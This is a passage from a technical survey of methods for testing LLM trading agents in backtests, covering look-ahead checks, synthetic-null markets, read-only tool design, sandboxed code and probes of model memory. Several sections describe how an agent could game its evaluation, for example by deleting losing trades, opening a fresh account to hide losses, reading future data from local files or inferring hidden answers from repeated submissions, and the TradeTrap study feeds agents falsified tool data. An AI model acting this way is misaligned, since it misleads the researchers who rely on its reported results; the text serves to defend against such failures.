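A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so comparing the decisions of two fresh runs would raise false alarms. The look-ahead check in rta-bench-1 compares the observations instead, meaning everything the harness showed the model. It works as follows:

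1. The harness loads a finished run, including every reply the model gave.
2. It picks a cut day and makes a copy of the market in which random values replace all prices and headlines after the cut.
3. It replays the run on this copy, using the recorded replies in place of new model calls. The agent's orders up to the cut therefore stay the same.
4. It compares each observation up to the cut with the original, byte for byte. Any difference fails the run.

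The check does this for three cut days, at 30%, 55% and 80% of the period. It compares every byte, so even a change in the last decimal of an average counts as a leak.

To test the check, Wang planted four kinds of leak in the harness, using four recorded runs from each of the three periods for each kind, or 48 cases. One leak joined headlines by calendar date, another added the next day's return to the prompt, and a third read headline times as four hours earlier than they were. These three reveal information from no more than a day ahead. The fourth dated one in every 20 headlines three days too early.

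With the usual cut days, the check caught all the leaks in 2020 and 2022 but missed every one-day leak in the four runs of 2026. It missed 12 of the 48 cases because of where the cuts fell. Suppose the agent decides on days 60 and 65 and the cut falls on day 63. A calendar-date join puts day 60's evening news into that day's prompt, but this news is the same in both copies because it comes before the cut. The evening news of day 63 differs, but the agent makes no decision that day. The check doesn't compare the prompts of day 65 because they come after the cut. If the cut falls on day 65 instead, that evening's news is random in the copy, so the day's prompt changes and the check catches the leak.

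In 2026, none of the three cuts fell on a decision day. When Wang moved each cut to the nearest decision day, the check detected all 48 planted leaks. It raised no false alarms in 24 replays of the unaltered harness, 12 with each set of cuts. Wang then applied the check with decision-day cuts to 109 recorded runs, and all passed.

Three cuts still leave most decision days untested. The check needs no model calls, so a researcher can place a cut on every decision day, or about 50 cuts for a year of weekly trading. Using several random futures for each cut would also help. If a leak reveals only whether a stock will rise tomorrow, a random price has roughly an even chance of matching the real direction, which would leave the prompt unchanged and the leak undetected.

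Fonseca shows that sampled tests are generally prone to such misses. Among 53 small data pipelines, 33 of which had leaks, a test that altered future data at a sample of dates missed 18 leaks. Some leaks affected only dates between the samples. Others changed the output only when future data crossed a threshold, and the altered data did not cross it. Fonseca built these cases to defeat such tests, so the miss rate does not indicate how often real checks fail.

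The alternative is to analyse the pipeline without running it. Fonseca's checker tracks when the data used in each calculation became available. If a ratio combines a price from 1 April with accounts from 28 April, the ratio is available from 28 April, even if a later step labels it 1 April. The checker rejects any decision that uses the ratio before then. It found all 33 leaks but also rejected 15 of the 20 clean pipelines, because it cannot detect when a calculation reads a future value without using it. The pipeline must also be written in a small formal language, whereas most backtests are ordinary programs. For most researchers, frequent cuts on decision days are more practical.

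### Artificial markets with nothing to predict

The look-ahead check examines only what the agent sees, so it misses orders filled at past prices. If the harness shows the agent a full day's prices and then fills its order at that morning's open, every observation is correct, but the agent could not have earned the return in a real market.

A synthetic-null test can catch this kind of error. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) runs the workflow, from preparing the data to placing the trades, on artificial markets where no strategy should make a profit beyond chance. A workflow that makes a statistically significant profit there fails the test. With the faulty fill above, an agent could buy the stocks that had risen during the day and make money even if every price were random.

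Nikolopoulos uses five artificial markets, each designed to catch different mistakes. One contains pure noise, two have calm and turbulent spells, and one has stocks that move together with a common factor. The fifth imitates recorded prices jumping back and forth across the spread. Suppose buyers offer $99.95 for a stock and sellers ask $100.05. After a trade at $99.95, the next recorded price is more likely to be higher than lower. A harness that lets the agent buy at $99.95 will record a profit, though a real buyer would have paid $100.05.

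Testing five markets gives a sound workflow five chances to fail by accident, so Nikolopoulos sets the false-alarm rate at 1% per market to keep the overall rate at 5%. A failure can still be a false alarm, as Xu and colleagues point out, and it does not show which step is faulty. Nikolopoulos also cautions that a pass does not certify the workflow. A pass is weak evidence when the effect is rare. In a simulation with a real but weak signal that was seldom active, the test detected the signal in 4.8% of cases, about as often as it would have raised a false alarm. A leak that affects only a few days could be just as hard to find this way, while the byte-for-byte comparison can detect a leak from one changed prompt.

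Synthetic-null tests are also expensive for language-model agents, because every artificial market needs new model calls and, if the agent reads news, artificial headlines. A researcher can cut the cost by replacing the agent with a simple trading rule, which tests how the harness handles dates and order fills but doesn't test the agent itself.

### Hashes and replayable records

These checks apply only to the data and code that produced the published result, so the researcher has to preserve both. A file hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file's contents. Changing a single price gives a different hash, so changes to the data are easy to detect. Cai and colleagues store a hash of their data with each run.

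Records in rta-bench-1 contain the hashes, settings, scores and every reply from the model. Replaying the replies must reproduce the published return, Sharpe ratio, drawdown and turnover, so nobody can submit a return that the recorded orders did not earn. Wang replayed all 91 runs of the main study and recovered every fill. Rerunning the models would not have worked as a check, because their replies can vary. Cai and colleagues found that some models do not give perfectly repeatable answers even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

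A matching hash shows that the data have not changed since the run, but they may have been wrong from the start. The look-ahead check has the same limit. It could catch Wang's misdated headlines because the original files still held the correct dates. If a news vendor had stamped a 16:05 headline as 15:55, the check would have passed. Comparing a sample of timestamps with an independent record, such as the regulator's acceptance times for company filings, can reveal these errors. If an agent can request more data, every tool it uses needs the same protection ("Letting the agent read data through tools it cannot write to").

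Even with perfect timestamps, a pass doesn't show whether the model remembers the period. A model that read about a company's collapse during training gets the same prompt whether the harness holds the real future or a random one. The run therefore passes, but the model may still use what it remembers to sell the shares just before the collapse. The 109 runs that passed Wang's check include runs of 2020 and 2022, which all six models may remember.

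## Letting the agent read data through tools it cannot write to

A harness can put all its data into one prompt, as in rta-bench-1, or let the agent look things up with tools, as in KTD-Fin. *QFinZero* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit for building tests in which agents use tools. The paper compares seven earlier systems and finds that six gave the agent prepared data. The exception is *AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), where agents start with their holdings and current prices and have to find everything else themselves.

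### What each design measures

With a single prompt, every model gets the same prices and headlines, so differences in returns come from how the models used them or from chance. But the researcher decides what the models see. If the prompt includes three headlines per stock, the agent can't look up more. A researcher who knows how the year ended may also pick indicators that happened to work.

An agent with tools has to decide what to look up, which is a large part of an investor's job, so the test measures both research and judgement. If one agent earns more than another, it may have found better data or judged the data better. Leaks are also harder to rule out. With a single prompt, the researcher checks one text for each decision, but a tool has to return correct data for every stock and period the agent might request.

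Models can also make mistakes when they call tools. Luo and colleagues gave eight models written instructions and compared their tool calls with reference answers. When one call was enough, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 out of 1 for choosing the right tool, 0.90 for filling in its parameters and 0.86 for getting the dates and times right. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.65, 0.55 and 0.67. Current models probably do better, but a harness should still count failed calls, because a low return may come from malformed requests.

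### Six tools and a forced decision

KTD-Fin gives the agent six read-only tools:

| Tool | What the agent supplies | What the tool returns |
|---|---|---|
| `get_market_context` | Nothing | The index, the number of stocks, the current day and the last day with data |
| `screen_candidates` | A measure to sort by and a number of stocks | A ranked list of stocks |
| `get_stock_snapshot` | A stock and a number of past days | Daily prices and volume, indicators and the previous close |
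| `compare_candidates` | Several stocks and the measures to compare | A side-by-side table |
| `portfolio_state` | Nothing | Holdings, cash and shares the agent can't sell until the next day |
| `risk_check` | Draft orders | Broken rules and the resulting portfolio weights |

Each trading day starts with a research phase, in which the agent may make up to 99 calls to these tools, in any order. If the harness cannot parse a call, it returns an error message and the research continues.

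In the submission phase, the harness forces the model to call one function, `submit_action`, so the model can't reply with text or another lookup. The submission is a list of orders in JSON, a text format for structured data. Each order includes the stock, whether to buy or sell, a confidence between 0 and 1, a reason of at least ten characters, and either a number of shares or a target weight in the portfolio, but not both.

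If the list breaks the format or a trading rule, the harness reports the error and lets the model try again. Zhu and colleagues describe up to three retries, although their published configuration lists two. If every attempt fails, the agent makes no trades that day.

This fallback prevents one bad reply from ending the run, but it also makes a technical failure look like a decision to hold. In a rising market, an agent that often fails to submit valid orders may benefit. KTD-Fin therefore reports how often submissions failed the format check separately from the share of days without orders, so readers can tell a cautious agent from one that can't format its orders correctly.

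### One call through the harness

Suppose that in a blind run the agent requests a 20-day snapshot of "asset_0042", and that this alias stands for the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai. The harness handles the call as follows:

1. It looks up the alias in its private table and finds the real ticker, SH600519.
2. It retrieves Moutai's prices up to the previous trading day and computes the indicators from them.
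3. It replaces the ticker with "asset_0042" and the calendar dates with day numbers.
4. It returns the result to the agent.

The agent gets Moutai's real returns and volatility under an alias, "asset_0042", instead of the company's name. The alias stays the same throughout a run so the agent can follow the stock, but the harness shuffles aliases between runs. When the agent submits an order for "asset_0042", the harness translates the alias back to Moutai before filling the order.

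Aliases need to replace real names in tool answers as well as in the prompt, because a single answer containing the real ticker would let the agent identify the alias for the rest of the run.

Some information remains even when the replacement works. In Zhu and colleagues' published trace, the first tool answer labels the current day as day 0 and the last day with data as day −3. The test period began on Monday, 1 April 2024, so the latest prices came from the Friday before. The agent can infer from the gap that a weekend or holiday has just passed, but not which one. The section "Keeping the model's memory out of its decisions" covers how well such masking works.

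### Returns with tools and with a fixed table

Zhu and colleagues compared three ways of giving information to an agent that runs on the model Step-3.5-Flash. They ran the agent over ten periods of about 43 trading days with five seeds. The table shows the median returns.

| What the agent could use | Named runs | Blind runs |
|---|---|---|
| Six tools | −2.11% | −1.83% |
| A fixed table of preselected stocks | −3.61% | −3.76% |
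| Stock names or aliases only | −0.16% | 0.00% |

The agent lost 1.5 percentage points less with tools than with the fixed table in named runs, and 1.9 points less in blind runs. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the tools, but the tools also covered the whole index, while the table covered only a small group of stocks that ranked high on certain indicators. The wider choice of stocks may explain the difference, and the result comes from a single model.

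The agent with no market data did best. In the blind runs it had nothing to base a trade on, so it kept its cash and avoided the losses of the other two.

For a cleaner comparison, researchers could record everything a tool-using agent looked up, put that data into one prompt, and give the prompt to a fresh copy of the model. Both would then have the same information and differ only in how they received it.

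### What read-only access protects

An agent with write access could delete a losing trade from the record. It could also do damage by accident. If it filled in a missing price in a shared data file, for example, it would change the results of every later run.

The protection depends on what the agent's program is permitted to do, not on what the tools are called. AI-Trader provides five tools, for prices, web search, news, arithmetic and trading. The trading tool can write, because it executes orders and updates the account's holdings and cash. This is safe if the agent can change the account only through that tool and the tool rejects orders the account can't pay for. In KTD-Fin, `submit_action` has the same role, and the harness checks each order before filling it.

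Fan and colleagues also describe agents that do calculations on a command line and read stock data from local files. Those files can't contain future prices in a live test, but in a backtest they may cover the whole period, and an agent could use the command line to read them without going through the price tool. It might also be able to overwrite them. The harness should therefore keep the full data on a system the agent's program cannot reach, and it should not give the agent access to administrative functions. For example, QFinZero's simulated broker has a function for creating accounts, which an agent could use to switch to a new account that doesn't show its earlier losses.

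If all data pass through the harness, it can log every request and answer with the simulated time. The log shows what data the agent had received when it made a decision, including whether it had looked up a company's prices before describing them in its reasons.

Using the log, the harness can also run the look-ahead check from rta-bench-1 on agents with tools. It repeats the recorded calls on the altered copy of the market and compares the answers. QFinZero supports this kind of work by replaying a period with identical data for every model.

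This check covers only the calls that the agent made, so it can miss leaks that another agent's requests would expose. The researcher should also test the tools directly, for example by requesting data with an end date after the simulated day or data on a stock that has not yet been listed.

### Future data and web search

A read-only tool can still return tomorrow's closing price. To prevent this, KTD-Fin's tools return market data only up to the previous trading day. QFinZero uses a time cursor, called `as_of_ts`, that sets the same cutoff for prices, news and events. The harness has to control this cursor, because an agent that could move it forward could read future data.

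Filtering whole records by date doesn't always work. Luo and colleagues store the time of a company's earnings announcement and the reported earnings in the same calendar record. Investors often know the date weeks ahead, but not the earnings. A calendar tool therefore has to return the date and hide the earnings until the announcement.

KTD-Fin instructs the agent to check the dates in tool results itself, in case a news or search tool returns something too recent. The current version has no such tools, but if it did, the warning would be a weak safeguard, because the agent would already have read an article by the time it noticed the article was from the future.

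Web search is the hardest tool to control. AI-Trader limits its search to information available up to the simulated time. This is easy in a live test, because later pages don't exist yet, but in a backtest the filter depends on the date attached to each page. An article dated March 2020 may have been corrected since, or may appear beside a list of today's headlines. The order of the results can also reveal later events, for instance if an obscure company's old press release ranks first because the company later became famous. Searching a fixed archive of pages saved at the time avoids most of these problems and lets the researcher repeat the search later.

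### False information from a working tool

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when tools return false information. They replayed one month of trading in about 100 Nasdaq stocks, starting with $5,000 and charging no costs. An agent that chose its own tools returned 7.81% without news, 11.59% with real news, and 5.26% when they added invented stories to the real news.

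In another test, they corrupted the price tool so that it showed Microsoft at $200 and Apple at $100, about 60% below their real prices. The agent spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. The next day the tool showed normal prices and the agent sold everything. A day later it mistakenly counted nine Apple shares among its holdings, and it made no trades.

The researchers also falsified the data the agents received about their own holdings. When the tool always reported zero shares of one stock, the agent kept buying more. The agent's return rose from 7.81% to 9.83% because the stock happened to go up. A good return therefore does not show that the tools worked correctly. A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, was shown a holding that never shrank, and it kept selling. The test allowed short selling, and the agent lost 61%.

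Yan and colleagues conclude that agents with a fixed sequence of steps resist fake news better than those that choose their own tools, but their evidence is thin. The fixed-sequence agent returned 5.83% with fake news, but the paper doesn't report how it did with real news, and its undisturbed runs in the other experiments returned only about 1%. The study also covers only one month, so luck may explain some of the smaller differences. The evidence that the false holding caused the 61% loss is more convincing, because the trades show how it happened.

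Even genuine news can mislead an agent. Fan and colleagues describe how DeepSeek-v3.1 read one report of a "structural slow bull" market, bought defensive shares without checking further, and missed a rally. A backtest should keep such reports, and even false ones that investors could read at the time, because judging them is part of the skill. It should not include errors introduced by the harness, since no investor would have faced them.

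Read-only tools also don't stop an agent from using what the model remembers. An agent can look up a stock's recent returns, buy it because it remembers how the stock did the following year, and cite the recent returns as its reason. The log would look the same if the agent had relied on those returns alone.

### When the agent writes its own code

Some researchers let the agent write code to search for trading signals, which gives it more freedom than a few tools would. That code can use data from after the simulated date, even if every price has the correct timestamp.

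*AQuA* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from an early version of its research system. One model wrote the code for each signal, and a second model reviewed it for look-ahead. One signal was meant to compare the shares traded since the market opened with a normal day's volume. The reviewer approved it, but the code divided by the current day's total volume, which nobody knows until the close.

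If 2 million shares have traded by 11:00, a ratio of 0.5 means the day's total will be 4 million, and a ratio of 0.1 means it will be 20 million. The agent can therefore tell from the signal at 11:00 whether a busy afternoon is coming.

The signal predicted returns far better than similar ones did, but the advantage disappeared when Guo and colleagues split the test data again. They then found the error by checking the code by hand. They think the reviewer, like the model that wrote the formula, considered what the formula was supposed to do but overlooked which minutes of data it actually used. The case shows that a backtest can't rely on review alone, but not that model review is useless, since they don't report how many other errors the reviewer caught.

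Guo and colleagues had the agent build signals from a fixed set of operations instead of writing its own code. Some operations summarise a stock's past up to the current moment, for example by calculating its volatility over the last 20 days. Others compare stocks at the same moment, for example by ranking them. Because no operation reads later data, no combination of them can either. The agent can't write the faulty signal because no operation divides by the full day's volume. The guarantee holds only if people programmed the operations correctly and the timestamps are accurate.

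Bai and Bian (2026), in *QBX*, check a similar set of building blocks automatically. Their program tracks when each value becomes known relative to the decision. For a decision made after the close, today's closing price has an offset of 0, yesterday's has −1, and a formula that uses tomorrow's price has +1. The program rejects any formula with a positive offset before loading market data. It caught all six formulas with planted leaks. Splitting the data into a training period and a test period caught none of them, because a leak improves the results in both.

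Only 2 of the 1,151 formulas that language models wrote without these restrictions contained a leak. However, a search for signals keeps the formulas with the best results, which are the most likely to leak. At the same rate, a search through 1,000 independent formulas would have about an 82% chance of including at least one leak. Bai and Bian acknowledge that their check, like the look-ahead check, misses errors in the underlying data.

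Statistical tests for luck cannot replace such restrictions. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, planted a strategy that used future data and had a Sharpe ratio of 35. It passed every test because the tests only rule out chance, and its profit came from knowing the future. Gencay's agent can build strategies only from approved parts, and the harness checks each part as the agent adds it. This also reduced ordinary errors. With GPT-4.1, 99 of 100 proposals were valid, whereas all 60 proposals from an earlier set-up without these checks were invalid.

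Other tasks, such as training a forecasting model, require the agent to write and run its own code. For these, *OpenFinGym* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) runs the code in a container, an isolated environment that has the training data and test inputs but not the correct answers. A program outside the container holds the answers and scores the forecasts. It also limits how often the agent can submit, because an agent with unlimited attempts could change one forecast at a time and work out the answers from how the score changes.

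Market data can reveal hidden answers, because one day's answer is often part of the next day's input. An agent forecasting Tuesday's close may find it in Wednesday's inputs if it can already see them. OpenFinGym tests the datasets it generates for leaks in the inputs, and its trading tasks show the agent the data one step at a time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may still know from published papers which forecasting methods worked well on the same data.

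## Testing what the model remembers of the period

A model can learn from later articles how one share moved on one day, as well as how a whole year went. On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose as much as 318% during the next day. Newspapers covered the jump for months. A model trained on those articles may associate Kodak and that date with a rise.

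A model may remember exact prices, such as the closing level of the S&P 500 on a certain day. It may remember only the direction of a move, for example that Kodak rose on 29 July 2020. Or it may know which companies later succeeded without recalling any dates. An agent that sees Nvidia's name in a backtest of 2020 can buy the stock because it knows the company later became one of the most valuable in the world.

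Researchers test what a model remembers of the period with probes, which are questions asked outside the trading run. Evidence is mixed on whether the model also uses what it recalls when it makes a decision.

### Asking for past prices

The simplest test gives the model a name and a date but no data. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o questions such as "What was the S&P 500 closing value on March 15, 2019?" The questions covered dates from January 1990 to February 2025, extending past the model's training cutoff of October 2023. In a second version, the prompt also included the two previous prices. The table shows how far off the model's prices were on average, and how often they moved in the right direction from the previous day or month.

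| Question | Error before cutoff | Error after cutoff | Direction right before cutoff | Direction right after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, daily | 0.6% | 16.9% | 81% | 46% |
| S&P 500, with two earlier prices | 0.5% | 0.6% | 81% | 54% |
| Meta, monthly | 0.4% | 29.6% | 99% | 50% |
| Apple, monthly | 36.4% | 15.5% | 73% | 30% |
| Apple, with two earlier prices | 5.9% | 4.1% | 84% | 56% |

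The first row is strong evidence of memory, since nobody could guess 33 years of daily index levels to within 0.6%. But the same measure can easily mislead when the prompt includes two earlier prices, as in the second row. The error there was tiny even for dates after the cutoff, because an index rarely moves far in a day.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that asking a question without context understates what the model remembers, because the errors for stocks such as Apple shrink when the prompt includes earlier prices. But Apple's error with context was even smaller after the cutoff, when the model had nothing to remember, so the earlier prices probably explain most of the improvement. Whether the model gets the direction of the price change right is better evidence here, although the results for single stocks after the cutoff cover only 5 to 12 months per stock. This measure can also mislead,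 because GPT-4o with context got the direction right about 74% of the time for the smallest fifth of companies, both before and after the cutoff.

Apple's error of 36% may also have a cause other than poor memory. Apple has split its shares several times, replacing each share with several cheaper ones, and later price tables show the old prices reduced to match. GPT-4o's answers for Apple were too low by 35% on average, which is consistent with the model having learned many of the adjusted prices. Meta did not split its shares during the test period, and its error was the lowest of the seven technology companies tested.

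GPT-4o's memory was much weaker for less famous companies. Over roughly the last ten years before the cutoff, with no context, it got the monthly direction right 80% of the time for the largest fifth of US companies and 49% of the time for the smallest fifth.

### Asking only for the direction

A trader doesn't need the exact price to profit, so Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, asked only about the direction. For Kodak, they asked Llama-3.3-70B whether the stock closed up or down on 29 July 2020, and told it to answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Before a model answers, it assigns a probability to each possible word. Gao and colleagues add two of these probabilities together:

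lookahead propensity = P(up) + P(down)

A value near 1 means the model answers with a direction, and a value near 0 means it answers "unknown". For Kodak, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

They asked this question for 91,357 headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023. The propensity was at least 0.95 in about 23% of cases and close to 0 in about 42%. For 2024, after the model's cutoff, it never exceeded 0.0001. The propensity was much lower when the question was about a company's investment spending in a given quarter. It was below 0.2 in 96% of those cases, presumably because few articles mention such figures.

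Gao and colleagues then tested whether the memory affects forecasts. They showed the model each headline and had it rate the news as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the stock. They used these ratings to explain the next day's return:

return = a × rating + b × propensity + c × (rating × propensity)

The full equation also adjusts for the company and the date. If c is positive, the ratings predict returns better when the model recalls the outcome. The estimates were 0.141 percentage points for a and 0.162 for c, and the estimate of c was highly significant. A good headline was therefore associated with a higher return than a neutral headline, by 0.14 points when the model recalled nothing and by 0.30 points when it was certain of the direction.

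This shows that memory and accuracy go together, but it is weaker evidence that memory causes the accuracy. The days a model recalls best tend to be days of heavy coverage and large price moves. A good headline could precede a larger rise on such days even if the model remembered nothing. In the 2024 data, c was not significant, as Gao and colleagues expected. But the propensity hardly varied that year, so the test had almost no chance of finding an effect. The ratings still predicted returns in 2024, so the model's forecasts can't all come from memory.

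### Changing only the date

Another way to test whether a model uses what it remembers is to ask the same question twice and change only the clue that could trigger the memory. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) does this with dates instead of company names. It gives a model US economic data for one month, as published at the time, and asks for eight hypotheses about where the market is heading. One version of the prompt includes the date and another hides it.

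Jia compares how often the model predicts a fall in 11 crisis months, such as October 2008, and in 36 calm ones. Suppose that when given dates, the model predicts a fall 70% of the time in crisis months and 40% of the time in calm months, a gap of 30 points. If the gap is 10 points without dates, the date effect is the difference between the two gaps, 20 points.

The date effect was significant for all six models from 2026, four of five from 2025, and none of the three 2024 models with usable results. For Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, the effect was 19 points. Jia also shifted the dates on real data by five and a half years. The bearish calls then tended to follow the false date instead of the data, most strongly for Claude Haiku 4.5.

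The date in the prompt clearly changes what these models predict, but it may not make their predictions more accurate. Jia measures how bearish the predictions are, not whether they come true. A model that turns bearish because the prompt says April 2020 has correctly remembered the mood of that month, but the market had already bottomed on 23 March and was recovering. An agent that acted on this memory would have missed part of the rebound.

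Two models seemed to remember outcomes without using them. Llama 3.1 70B and the older Qwen3-30B-A3B both recalled market directions up to their cutoffs, but neither showed a significant date effect. The estimated effect for Qwen3-30B-A3B was 6 points (95% interval −10 to +24), so its true effect could still be as large as that of Qwen3.6-27B.

### Trading on names alone

KTD-Fin's memory-only mode gives the agent no market data, to test whether the model will trade on memory alone. The prompt allows the model to act on any view it has about a stock or to submit no orders.

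In this mode, Step-3.5-Flash had a median loss of 0.16% with real names and kept its cash with aliases. So the names alone were enough to make it trade, but the trades didn't make money. The loss is smaller than the 0.2% it would cost to buy and sell the whole portfolio once. In one of the ten test periods, the CSI 300 rose by 24%, so a model that remembered that rally could have profited from almost any stock. But a median over ten periods could hide one such success, and Zhu and colleagues ran this mode on only one model.

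The model's stated reasons in runs with price data suggest that it used the companies' reputations. It bought Kweichow Moutai partly because the company was the "liquor leader", which the model could not have learned from prices. Zhu and colleagues also cite a reason that mentions a jump in the chip maker SMIC on 18 October, and argue that the model must have remembered the date. This example is less convincing, because the model may have seen the jump in the data. One test period began on Monday, 21 October 2024, when the latest day in the data was 18 October.

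### Remembering without using

The clearest case of a model that remembers but doesn't profit comes from rta-bench-1. Wang asked each model, without giving it any data, how a named stock had moved over a given 20-day window. For 2022, GPT-5.6 Luna's guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For windows after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

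Other models remembered less of 2022. The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.24 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B. A model would also get a high correlation if it remembered only that technology shares fell and energy shares rose in 2022, rather than how each stock performed.

Wang then had GPT-5.6 Luna forecast the next 20 days from the same data with and without the real names. The names did not improve the forecasts, which scored 0.047 lower with names than without on a standard measure of how well forecasts separate two outcomes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

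Other studies suggest that memory can have a large effect. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) collected ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation in real time and found them largely inaccurate and out of date. When the prompt only asked ChatGPT to forecast as if it were a past date, the forecasts were about as good as standard benchmarks. Jia also cites Profit Mirage, a study of trading agents whose Sharpe ratios fell by more than half after the cutoff ("Why scores before and after the training cutoff do not measure contamination").

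Model size explains some of the differences in what models recall, but it explains less well whether they use it. The small Llama 3.2 3B recalled almost nothing in Wang's probe. But Jia found a date effect of 24 points in a Qwen3.6 model that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each word, and none in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Newer models were more likely to show the effect, though Jia could not tell whether more recent text or a change in training methods caused this. GPT-5.6 Luna is recent and recalls well, so neither its size nor its age explains why the names didn't help.

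How well known the stocks are can't explain it either. Models remember large companies best, and rta-bench-1 contains only large companies, so company names should have helped more there than almost anywhere else.

The form of the question is a better explanation. Llama-3.3-70B seemed to use its memory when Gao and colleagues showed it headlines, while the closely related Llama 3.1 70B showed no date effect on Jia's economic data. A headline describes a specific event, and the model may have read about that event and its outcome in the same article. A company name next to a table of returns and averages is a much weaker reminder of what happened over the next 20 days. Inflation and economic growth are even easier to recall than the events in headlines, because only a few official figures come out each year and thousands of articles repeat them.

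The horizon probably matters too. Suppose a model knows that a stock tripled over five years. That is an average gain of about 0.4% a week, while a stock with a yearly volatility of 30% typically moves by about 4% a week. An agent that uses this knowledge to buy the stock and hold it for five years triples its money, but the knowledge hardly helps with a forecast for next week. None of these studies varied only the horizon, so this is a guess.

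Some effects may also be too small for a short test to detect. Gao and colleagues' estimates imply that daily returns in their sample had a standard deviation of about 4.3%. A simple comparison would need roughly 5,600 headlines in each group to detect a difference of 0.162 percentage points between days the model remembered and days it had forgotten. An agent that makes a few hundred trades a year could therefore benefit from its memory without the effect being detectable in its returns.

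These results suggest that dates and major events are more likely than company names alone to bring the model's memory into an agent's trades. A researcher can test this by rerunning the prompts from a finished run with only the names or the dates changed, then comparing the new orders with the old ones. Comparing a full named run with a full blind run also shows how such changes add up over a year ("Keeping the model's memory out of its decisions").

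### Why a failed probe proves little

A model can fail to answer a question even when the answer is in its weights. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o about US economic growth after 2010 and told it to use only earlier knowledge. When both the general instructions and the question contained this rule, the model refused to answer for 38 of 51 quarters. When only the general instructions contained it, the model refused once, and 98% of its answers correctly placed growth above or below 2.5%. Testing only the first version would have suggested that the model had forgotten most of the period.

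A probe can also miss a memory by testing the wrong clue. For GPT-5.4-mini, adding the date to Jia's economic data widened the gap between crisis and calm months by 14 points, and adding other details that identified the period widened it by another 19. Testing the date alone would have missed more than half of the effect.

Technical settings can also affect a probe's results, so a probe should use the same version of the model, with the same settings, as the backtest. Jia asked Kimi K2.6, a model that reasons at length before answering, to work out the date of each month's data. For 256 of 258 months, it reached its output limit without giving an answer. When Jia stored the weights of Qwen3.6-27B with higher numerical precision, the date effect fell from 19 points to 6 and was no longer significant.

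Probes can also suggest memories that a model doesn't have. Three small Llama models kept answering "up" or "down" even for months after their cutoffs, but they were guessing, since their answers for earlier months were right only 43% to 50% of the time. Researchers need to check confident answers against the real outcomes before treating them as memories.

A useful probe includes some events the model almost certainly knows, such as Kodak's jump, because a probe that misses those is unlikely to detect anything subtler. It should also use several wordings, count refusals separately from wrong answers, and cover the stocks and dates in the backtest. These tests don't have to be expensive. Jia's full set cost $19 for GPT-5.4-mini and $29 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Gao and colleagues' method requires the model's word probabilities, which some providers don't offer, but Jia avoids this requirement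 by asking each question 20 times and counting the answers.

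## Why scores before and after the training cutoff do not measure contamination

Probes can show that a model remembers a period, but not how much of an agent's return came from that memory. To estimate this, researchers usually run the agent on one period before the model's training cutoff and one after it, and treat any drop in results as the effect of contamination. This comparison is easy to run with any model, but results can drop for other reasons, and they may not drop even when the earlier test is contaminated.

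*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng et al., 2025) applied the check to five agents, including FinMem, FinAgent and TradingAgents. All five ran on GPT-4o, whose training cutoff is October 2023, and traded Nasdaq-100 stocks from April to September 2021 and from July to December 2024. The researchers chose these periods because the market returned about the same in both, 13.8% and 13.4%. Every agent did worse in the second period, with total returns 50% to 72% lower and Sharpe ratios 51% to 62% lower. The researchers attribute these drops to the model's memory. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) still cites the drop in Sharpe ratios in its discussion of look-ahead bias.

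*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) compared the same two periods using five large technology stocks and an open-source trading program called AI Hedge Fund. Buying and holding the five stocks returned 25.3% in 2021 and 24.8% in 2024. The table shows by how many percentage points each strategy beat or trailed that return.

| Strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
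| Agent with Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| Agent with DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Buy recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buy recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random positions | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |
| Moving-average rule | −27.8 | −17.8 | +9.9 |

Benhenda calls these differences alpha, although they don't adjust for how much market risk each strategy took.

### The market changed too

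The last four strategies in the table have no training data, yet the results of three of them changed by about 10 points between the periods. Different strategies can do well in two periods with the same market return, for example if recent losers recover in one and keep falling in the other. The language models' drops of 15 to 22 points are larger, so memory may explain part of them. But the agents set their portfolio weights only about six times in each period, so luck could have had a large effect.

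Li and colleagues tested only language-model agents in their two periods, so their results don't show how much the performance of a strategy without memory would have changed. They write that returns collapse to "a statistical zero" after the cutoff, but this seems to conflict with another of their tests. Between July 2024 and June 2025, TradingAgents with GPT-4o beat buying and holding on all six assets they tried. On Nvidia, it returned 59.3%, compared with 27.8% for holding the stock.

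Researchers also altered the prices, news and indicators that the agents saw, and treated unchanged decisions as evidence of memory. FinMem made the same decision as before in 82% of cases, and TradingAgents in 69%. This shows that the agents often ignored their data, but not that they remembered the outcomes. An agent that always buys would make the same decision in 100% of cases without remembering anything.

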